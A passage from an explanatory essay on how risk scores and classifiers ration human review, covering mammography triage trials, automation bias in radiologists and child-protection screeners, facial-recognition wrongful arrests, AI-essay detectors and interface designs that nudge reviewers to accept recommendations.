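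The other version stayed within the limit, at 1.15%, and decided 98.6% of cases automatically. But a single threshold applied to every clause would have produced an error rate of 0.90%, so sending some clauses to human reviewers did not improve accuracy. The 2% limit was also a weak test, because only about 0.6% of the clauses were positive. Software that marked every clause negative would have met the limit without finding any of the positive ones. A limit on total errors treats false positives and false negatives alike, which the cost rule is meant to avoid.

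*PinSieve*, Pinterest's system for finding low-quality content, automates less, because its scores can pass an item but never remove one. Models that cost less to run handle the easy cases first, and PinSieve scores only the doubtful ones. It passed 41.99% of doubtful items without review, up from 20.48% under the previous system, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower, at 13.18%. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next.

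At that miss rate, about 13 in every 100 low-quality items in the doubtful group pass unread. This may be acceptable for dull pictures, but it would be alarming for plans to hurt people. Pinterest estimates the rate from its audits, giving more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. If auditors check one passed item in 50, each bad item they find counts as 50.

The human band also affects the data available for retraining the model. Reviewers label everything that PinSieve sends them but only a sample of what it passes, so the labeled items don't represent the traffic as a whole. In one offline test that let the lower-scoring half of items pass, the model missed 71.92% of the bad items after retraining on its known errors, compared with 15.56% after retraining on a random sample.

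### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence on using a score to ration human review. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan, and many countries are short of radiologists. An older feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, estimated what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring scans. One threshold would have cut reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers, while a higher one would have cut it by 47% and missed 7%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the workload saving depends on the chosen threshold, so a saving in one programme isn't a fixed property of the software.

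In the MASAI trial in Sweden, at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the scores, along with marks on suspicious areas of the higher-scoring scans, so the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of showing them this information.

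*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% higher detection rate. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Some of the extra cancers were at a very early stage and might never have caused harm, although the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade ones.

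The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 82 cases against 93 according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI support, so it narrowly passed. The trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and women without cancer were equally likely to get a clear result in both groups.

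An earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how well the score ordered the scans in the AI group:

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software also flagged the 490 scans with the highest scores, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If recall had depended on the score alone, all 490 women would have returned for tests, at least 300 of them probably needlessly. Even among these top scores, the radiologists' judgement raised the share of recalled women who had cancer from about 28% to 72%.

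It is harder to say whether radiologists needed to read the 30,464 lowest-ranked scans, which yielded six cancers. Another trial left low-risk scans to software alone. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that, among 31,301 women, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But the abstract on cancer.fr reports that recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed. The Swedish results may not apply directly elsewhere. Hernström and colleagues caution that the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in a programme that already recalled few women.

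### When automatic action makes sense

There is a good case for acting on some scores without human review. Reading a million conversations a day, at a minute each, would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and users might object more to people reading their conversations than to a few software errors. Software is also much faster. In a British study of Google's mammography system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the median time from scan to completed reading was 17.7 minutes for the AI and 2.08 days for the first human reader.

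Software can also be more consistent than people. Atri stresses that a fixed model gives the same clause the same score every time, so a regulator can rerun a decision and check it. This depends on the model. When Sava and colleagues reran a language model on the same programs, some of its answers changed. Automatic removal can also spare reviewers from seeing traumatic material. Once investigators have confirmed that an image shows child abuse, making another person look at each new copy harms the reviewer and adds to the intrusion on the child.

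The cost formula gives the right threshold only if the scores are real probabilities, so they must be calibrated on current traffic. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold using scans from 2016, then ran it on new scans in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. It still ranked scans very well, with an AUC of 0.98, but it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks.

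Checking a threshold takes many cases. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen cases just above it and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate there is below 1%. Thirty cases without a mistake would rule out only error rates above roughly 10%.

Automatic action is easiest to defend when a mistake does little harm and somebody can quickly reverse it. For example, a platform can hide an image behind a warning that viewers can click through even if the probability that the image is violent is fairly low, but it needs much stronger evidence to delete the account that posted it.

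A working appeals process reduces the harm of a wrongful action, which lowers the bar in the formula. Suppose a missed case does 10 units of harm and a wrongful suspension does 1 unit for each day it lasts. If the company corrects its mistakes within a day, the bar for suspension is 1/11, or about 9%. If they last 130 days, roughly as long as the Calgary DJ had waited for an answer from Meta, the bar is 130/140, or about 93%. A company with a slow appeals process therefore needs far better evidence before it lets a score suspend anyone.

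## How seeing a score changes a reviewer's judgement

The calculation that favoured sending doubtful cases to a person assumed that reviewers always reach the right answer. But they make mistakes, and the score can cause some of them. Reviewers often see the score, and even when they don't, they know that a case reached them because software ranked it highly.

### Two errors of automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. At the imaginary chat service, a reviewer might make this error by banning a novelist over a highlighted message about poison, even though the next message mentions chapter four of the novel.

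A reviewer makes an error of omission when they miss something because the software didn't flag it. Suppose the software highlights an angry insult in a long conversation. The reviewer checks the insult, decides it is harmless and closes the case without reading a later message that names a school and a date. This is different from missing plans that never reach the queue, which better judgement couldn't have caught because no reviewer saw them.

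According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people rely on software more when a task is complex or time is short, and less when they expect to be held accountable for their decisions. A long queue puts reviewers under time pressure. It can also lead them to assume that a conversation involves wrongdoing because of its place in the queue. In the earlier example, that assumption would usually be wrong, since most of the highest-ranked conversations were innocent.

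### Anchors, order and rare cases

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number you see. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65.

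Unlike the wheel, a risk score carries real information, so a reviewer should take some account of it. But the reviewer may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a message about poison put a conversation in the top 500, where 12% of conversations involve a plan. The reviewer then treats that message as fresh evidence, five times as common in real plans as in harmless conversations. This raises the odds from 12/88 to 60/88, a 41% chance of a plan. But the score already reflected the message, so the reviewer has learned nothing new. The reviewer's judgement seems to confirm the score independently, although both are based on the same words.

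The order of cases can also affect judgement. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that US asylum judges were more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. A reviewer working down a ranked list sees the most alarming cases first, which might make later cases look mild by comparison or lead the reviewer to expect guilt. The asylum study doesn't show which is more likely.

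People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of conversations behave similarly, they will be more alert to true cases at the top of the queue, where ranking gathers them. Further down, where true cases are much rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

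### When people stop believing the alerts

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the software after too many false alarms, which hospitals call alert fatigue. So few of the chat service's flagged conversations involve a plan that a reviewer could dismiss them all unread and almost always be right, while missing every conversation that did involve one.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because an override can be good judgement, as when a doctor already knows about a drug interaction and accepts it, or it can be a warning dismissed unread, which may harm a patient.

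A related habit is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when they know it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best judge will often be wrong. Reviewing a chat can involve both deciding whether a message contains a threat, which is mostly diagnosis, and predicting whether its author will carry it out, which is forecasting.

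Disregarding a flag can do as much harm as following one, as the delayed lung cancer diagnoses in the English chest X-ray trial showed. The trial didn't establish whether reviewers disregarded flags because of alert fatigue.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is reported in Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

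| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A more recent randomised trial suggests that training in AI doesn't remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases. They could consult a language model's recommendations, but were free to ignore them and to use their ordinary reference sources. One group's recommendations were all sound, while the other's contained deliberate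 errors in three cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

These experiments measure how badly people do when the software is wrong. They can't show whether people would be better off without it, which also depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with correct advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the reviewer's accuracy with the software is

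$$0.95(1-w) + 0.45w = 0.95 - 0.5w$$

The advice helps when *w* is below 30%. If 5% of the advice is wrong, accuracy rises to 92.5%, even though this reviewer is badly biased whenever the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their main suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made half of theirs wrong in the flawed set. Both rates are far higher than a hospital should tolerate. But a higher average accuracy does not help the people harmed by the remaining errors.

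### A risk score can change what people care about

A score can also change the decision of a reviewer who interprets its prediction correctly. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a risk score changes only people's estimates of risk or also how heavily they weigh risk against other goals, such as a defendant's freedom.

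Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the US public online. Some dealt with criminal defendants awaiting trial and others with applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, Green and Chen randomly chose who would see a risk score. They also randomly assigned about a quarter of the participants to estimate risks and the rest to make decisions, because asking the same person to do both would have drawn attention to risk even when no score was shown. They then compared decisions about people whom participants saw as equally risky.

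For loans, seeing the score made participants' risk estimates more accurate and cut the average estimated chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Yet the rejection rate rose slightly, from 22.1% to 23.1%, because participants had become more cautious at a given level of estimated risk. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

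In the bail setting, participants who saw the score gave more weight to differences in risk. They were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with an estimated risk of 60%. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that this change reduced detention overall but widened the gap in detention between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points. In the loans setting, the corresponding change made the rejection rate 8.3 points higher than better predictions alone would have.

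Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score were, if anything, less supportive of basing decisions on risk, so an institution probably couldn't find the problem by asking its reviewers.

The experiment has clear limits. The participants were not judges or loan officers, their answers sent nobody to jail, and Green and Chen had to infer the decision-makers' view of each risk from other participants' estimates. Still, it raises a concern that more accurate scores would not resolve. A danger score measures only danger, not other considerations such as a user's privacy or the harm of a needless police visit. Reviewers may then give danger more weight than the institution decided it should have.

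### The Allegheny hotline

Child-protection hotlines provide unusually good evidence on how professionals use scores in real cases. Hotline staff, called screeners, decide whether to send an investigator to a family after someone reports possible abuse or neglect. They have limited time and receive many more reports than investigators can follow up. An unnecessary visit can frighten and stigmatise a family, but a child can die if screeners miss a real case.

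Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool uses county records, including past child-protection reports, court cases and time in jail, to estimate the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. It converts this estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows screeners the highest score among the children in the household. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that before the tool was introduced, screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and only three in four of the highest-risk ones.

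The tool affects only part of the hotline's work. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so staff have discretion mainly over reports of neglect. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label in place of the number, and the form defaults to an investigation. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that a supervisor must explicitly approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, a low-risk label steers the screener away from investigating. Screeners need no special approval to investigate these families, so the low-risk label is easier to override.

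Staff often depart from the tool's recommendation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they agreed with 61% of the automatic flags for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. The county's 2024 summary cites earlier research in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of them. By either figure, the approval rule didn't lead supervisors to accept every flag automatically. But the 2024 summary also describes interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Staff knew so little about how the score worked that some reran it with slightly different information to see what would change.

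The default still changed which families were investigated. Before the tool arrived, the county investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the flag, and afterwards it investigated 71%, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. Its overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the tool, find that it narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children by about three percentage points, mostly among the high-risk cases where the default applies. Judging by later removals from home, they also find fewer missed cases and fewer needless investigations in both groups. Removals are an imperfect measure, because a child whose family nobody investigates is less likely to be removed, whatever is happening at home.

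The evidence is mixed on whether the extra investigations were worthwhile. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) examined a later version of the tool. Investigations of families under the high-risk default rose substantially, but the probability that the county accepted a family for services after an investigation fell by eight percentage points. Other policy changes may have caused part of that fall, since acceptance also declined among the abuse cases that the tool doesn't affect.

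### When the displayed scores were wrong

A software fault made it possible to study how screeners respond to wrong scores. During the tool's first year or so, database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so screeners saw the wrong score, though most errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with staff's decisions.

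Screeners considered more than the displayed score when deciding which cases to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. These choices were sensible, since after investigation the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

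Staff were also less likely to act on a high-risk flag when it was mistaken. They investigated 66% of all cases with the flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. The county hadn't told them which flags were wrong, but they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still showed the missing history correctly.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examined the fault again with a more careful statistical analysis. They confirmed that screeners avoided errors of omission, but found signs of errors of commission where the flag required a supervisor's approval. In those cases, screeners seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because staff followed wrong flags less often than right ones, but perhaps still investigated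 wrongly flagged cases more often than they would have without a flag.

The estimate is only weak evidence because it rests on 41 wrongly flagged cases and didn't meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The fault also didn't affect cases at random. The underestimated cases were riskier than their true scores suggested, so some of the difference in screeners' behaviour may reflect the families rather than skill at spotting mistakes. Still, the estimate fits what one would expect when following a flag takes one decision and rejecting it takes two.

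### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that a score can improve human decisions comes from a hotline without such a default. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about six social workers discussed each report and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. For a random half of the households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, based almost entirely on the family's past contact with child protection.

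Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require it or monitor whether they did. The teams' notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available. They still investigated about 30% of reports, the same as without the score.

But among the 3,431 children whom Grimon and Mills could follow long enough through hospital records, those whose teams had access to the score later had 29% fewer injury-related hospital visits (0.15 per child instead of 0.21). The standard error implies a reduction of between about 6% and 51%. Grimon and Mills chose this group after registering their study plan, which is a reason for some caution, although they report similar results for the full sample. The trial was also part of a research programme whose leaders include the tool's developer.

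Teams with the score didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found an existing injury in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. In their notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed the team to think harder about the current report, which the software didn't take into account. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the team to consider the family's past.

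This explanation fits the use of a score to direct attention. It also bears on whether the county should have required an investigation above some score. Grimon and Mills think such a rule would have added little. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but got no investigation went on to suffer much more harm than average, so a compulsory visit might have helped them. When teams could see the score, the high-scoring children they left alone came to little more harm than the average child. Investigating every child who scored 20 would have increased the county's investigations by a fifth, and most of the extra visits would have gone to families the teams had good reason to leave alone.

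### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

A larger but weaker study found smaller effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared screening decisions made with and without a risk score in a county in the western United States. Screening teams there met twice a day, but because of a technical limitation, the county could display its score only in the morning sessions. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool.

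Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and, when they did follow one up, to choose a gentler form of assessment more often. It had no clear effect on high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. They may have learned from the score, or they may have kept looking at it without letting it influence them.

The comparison is far less reliable than a randomised trial. Morning and afternoon teams saw different mixes of reports, and morning teams investigated more of them overall (48% compared with 37%). The researchers say they used a before-and-after comparison to deal with such differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't separate morning from afternoon sessions before the tool arrived because the timestamps were unreliable. Adding statistical controls reduces the estimated fall in investigations of low-risk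 reports, relative to the very lowest-risk group, from 13 percentage points to seven.

The study's interface showed a category beside each score, from very low to very high, coloured from green to red. Teams were more likely to investigate reports just over the line from orange to red than reports just below it, although the underlying risk was almost identical. If this finding is sound, the label influenced teams more than the small difference in risk could justify. But two of the other three boundaries showed no effect, and crossing from very low to low risk unexpectedly made an investigation less likely. The jump at red might therefore be due to chance.

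Haim and Vaithianathan draw a different lesson about compulsory rules than Grimon and Mills do. They suggest that agencies consider investigating every high-risk case unless the team gives reasons not to, partly because the score predicted later removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. But screeners must decide whether a new report meets the legal standard for an investigation, and the score doesn't take into account what that report alleges. Grimon and Mills judged decisions by children's injuries instead of removals, which is a better test of whether a rule would protect children.

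### Why the hotline results look better

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most of the time, while the Allegheny screeners often spotted wrong scores. The screeners did better partly because they had information the software lacked. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw the same few facts the model had used, plus the defendant's race and sex in the bail cases, so they had little basis for knowing when the model was wrong. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the original records, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

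Discussion probably helps too. A Colorado worker who wanted to follow the score had to persuade about five colleagues, one of whom might have noticed something in the report that contradicted it, while a content moderator working alone has nobody to object. But neither field study varied team size, so it is only a reasonable guess that discussion helps.

Whether reviewers are free to ignore the software may matter less than whether anything makes that harder. Colorado's teams and the Pakistani doctors could both ignore it without a supervisor's permission, yet the doctors still did worse with flawed advice. The Allegheny screeners did need permission, and they showed the only sign in the field evidence of reviewers following wrong flags.

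The studies also measured different things. The laboratory experiments planted many errors and counted how often people accepted them. The Colorado trial measured the overall effect of a tool with its usual mix of good and bad predictions. Children could have benefited on average even if the teams followed many of the bad ones. So the hotline results don't refute the experiments, and the Colorado trial isn't evidence that a company's reviewers will catch a classifier's mistakes.

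### People and software against the better of the two

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does.

People and software together tended to outperform either alone on tasks where people were better than the software. Where the software was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. As software improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the usual promise that a human makes the final decision will become a weaker guarantee of accuracy.

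Grimon and Mills made a similar comparison for the Colorado hotline. Using assumptions that favoured the software, they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams that saw the score still appeared to protect children slightly better than this rule would have, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The software could rank families by their history, but a first report of serious abuse in a family with no history might score near the bottom, and only someone who had heard the report would know to investigate.

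A chat service's reviewers might not have such an advantage. If the classifier has processed the whole conversation and the reviewer sees only the same text, the reviewer can improve on the classifier's decisions only by understanding the text better or by learning more, for example from earlier conversations or by asking the user. A reviewer who can do neither may still be worth having, because someone should be accountable for a ban or a call to the police. But the service would have no good reason to assume that the reviewer makes its decisions more accurate.

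## Disclaimers, default answers and override rules

The simplest way to try to stop reviewers from relying on a score is to tell them not to. The imaginary chat service could quickly add "This score is not a decision" above every conversation in its queue. Police departments and universities have used similar warnings for years, with discouraging results.

### Facial recognition leads that became arrests

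Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the closest ones. Departments commonly call these results investigative leads, meaning that officers may use them to decide whom to investigate but need other evidence before making an arrest.

Unless someone sets a minimum score, the search returns names even when the culprit isn't in the database. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and the software ranks him first in 90% of those. The person at the top of the list is then the culprit in 45% of all searches and innocent in the other 55%. That makes the top name an excellent lead for a detective with no suspects, but far too weak a basis for an arrest.

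The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes what officers did with such leads. Reporters identified 75 US departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

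The count is of departments, not arrests, so it doesn't show how often officers ignore the warning. A department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every week. Some investigators clearly do treat a match as a lead. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal agents who used facial recognition also gathered phone location data and social media posts. But at most of the departments where the Post could check, a written policy had not prevented arrests based on a match alone.

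In the St. Louis area, detectives added an eyewitness identification to the match, and it made things worse. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform. Months later, a detective searched more than 250,000 mug shots using a blurry image of one attacker, whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy barred officers from using the results as the "sole basis for any decision". The detective chose Christopher Gatlin from the candidates, and officers showed Feldman a lineup of six photographs. Feldman, who had a brain injury from the beating, told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, then settled on Gatlin after prompting from a second detective.

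Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification in February 2024 after watching a recording of the lineup, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

Even a properly run lineup is poor corroboration for a facial recognition match, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time, but picks an innocent lookalike 70% of the time. If the suspect had a 45% chance of being guilty before the lineup, the witness's choice raises it only to 48%. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the other five people in the lineup did, the witness would pick him about one time in six, and the same choice would raise the chance of guilt to 80%. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an article by Yu and Wessler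 for the American Civil Liberties Union, names 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after false matches and attributes at least seven of the arrests to tainted lineups.

A warning also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her. According to Yu and Wessler, police concealed their reliance on the software from the court when they applied for a warrant.

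Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His lawsuit says that the department's own policy allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo for $10 million.

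Detroit has replaced its warning with a prohibition. In 2024, to settle a case brought by Robert Williams, another man on the ACLU's list, the city agreed that officers would not seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law. A rule like this is easier to enforce than general advice to be careful, because a supervisor or judge can refuse the warrant. The ACLU's list has three wrongful arrests in Detroit before the settlement and none after it, but this is weak evidence that the rule works, since such cases can take years to become public.

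### Essays flagged as AI-written

Universities use detection software to estimate how much of a student's essay a language model wrote. Turnitin warns that its widely used detector "may not always be accurate" and shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025).

Australian Catholic University used the detector despite the warning. In 2024 the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% of them involving AI. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that many of the accused students had done nothing wrong.

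It is much less clear how many students were wrongly accused. A summary at the top of NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* (2025) treats all of the nearly 6,000 cases as wrongful accusations, but that is the number of cases the university opened. The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said investigators had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500, but the university disputes the total, and the referrals include cases that had nothing to do with AI. Dismissals also don't count students whom the university wrongly found guilty.

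An investigation can harm a student even if the case is dismissed. Madeleine, a nursing student, was applying for graduate jobs during a six-month investigation, with "results withheld" on her transcript. A warning about what the university may conclude from a score does not prevent this harm. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

Turnitin's advice is also difficult to follow because a lecturer who doubts the detector may have nothing to check except the essay, whereas a detective who doubts a match can check an alibi. Other evidence has to come from sources such as earlier drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago, a student magazine, that many early allegations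 had nonetheless relied solely on the Turnitin score. The service still considers the detector unreliable and had little reason to flatter the university, but it said that staff training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters.

AI use in essays is common, unlike plans for violence. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's figures for October 2025 to April 2026, which show that 53.6% of Australian submissions used some AI and 10% contained more than 80% AI-written text. These figures come from Turnitin's own system, so they can't be used to check it, but they give a rough base rate. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 essays are mostly AI-written, and that a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 8,000 essays correctly and 900 wrongly, so about one flagged student in ten would be innocent. Some of the others might have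 used AI in ways their course allowed.

### Making agreement the easy answer

Even after reviewers read the warning, the form they fill in can make it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. The Allegheny hotline did this by requiring a supervisor's approval to reject a high-risk flag. A subtler method is to ask for reasons only from reviewers who disagree.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends immigration actions for staff to consider and lists cases in order of priority. The campaign group Privacy International explains in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official with a backlog therefore has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, and less time to reconsider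 afterwards.

The Home Office describes IPIC very differently in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the UK's information regulator. It says that IPIC "provides recommendations only", and that the department sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in a separate casework system before anything happens, so accepting takes more work than it first appears. It is also sensible to ask staff why they reject a recommendation, since their answers can help correct the tool's rules.

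The regulator accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep some details secret, not whether staff reviewed cases properly. Privacy International raised that issue with the same regulator in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) says that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents show that the form favours acceptance, but neither of the group's two accounts gives a rejection rate, so they don't show how much difference this makes. The absence of targets doesn't settle the matter either, because staff can accept nearly everything without a target.

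Labels can also encourage agreement. "Match" suggests that the software has identified somebody, whereas "candidate" makes clear that someone still has to check. Colours may have a similar effect. In the western US county, hotline teams seemed to react when a score turned red.

In Spain, police use a tool called VioGén to assign a risk level to women who have reported domestic violence, based on how likely they are to suffer more of it. Police discreetly check on women at the lowest levels from time to time, while women at the highest level get an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. About 8% of women at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk have reported further harm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.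 The levels put these two groups in the right order, but a risk of one in 12 isn't negligible. An officer who saw "8 in 100 report further harm" instead of "negligible" might well decide differently.

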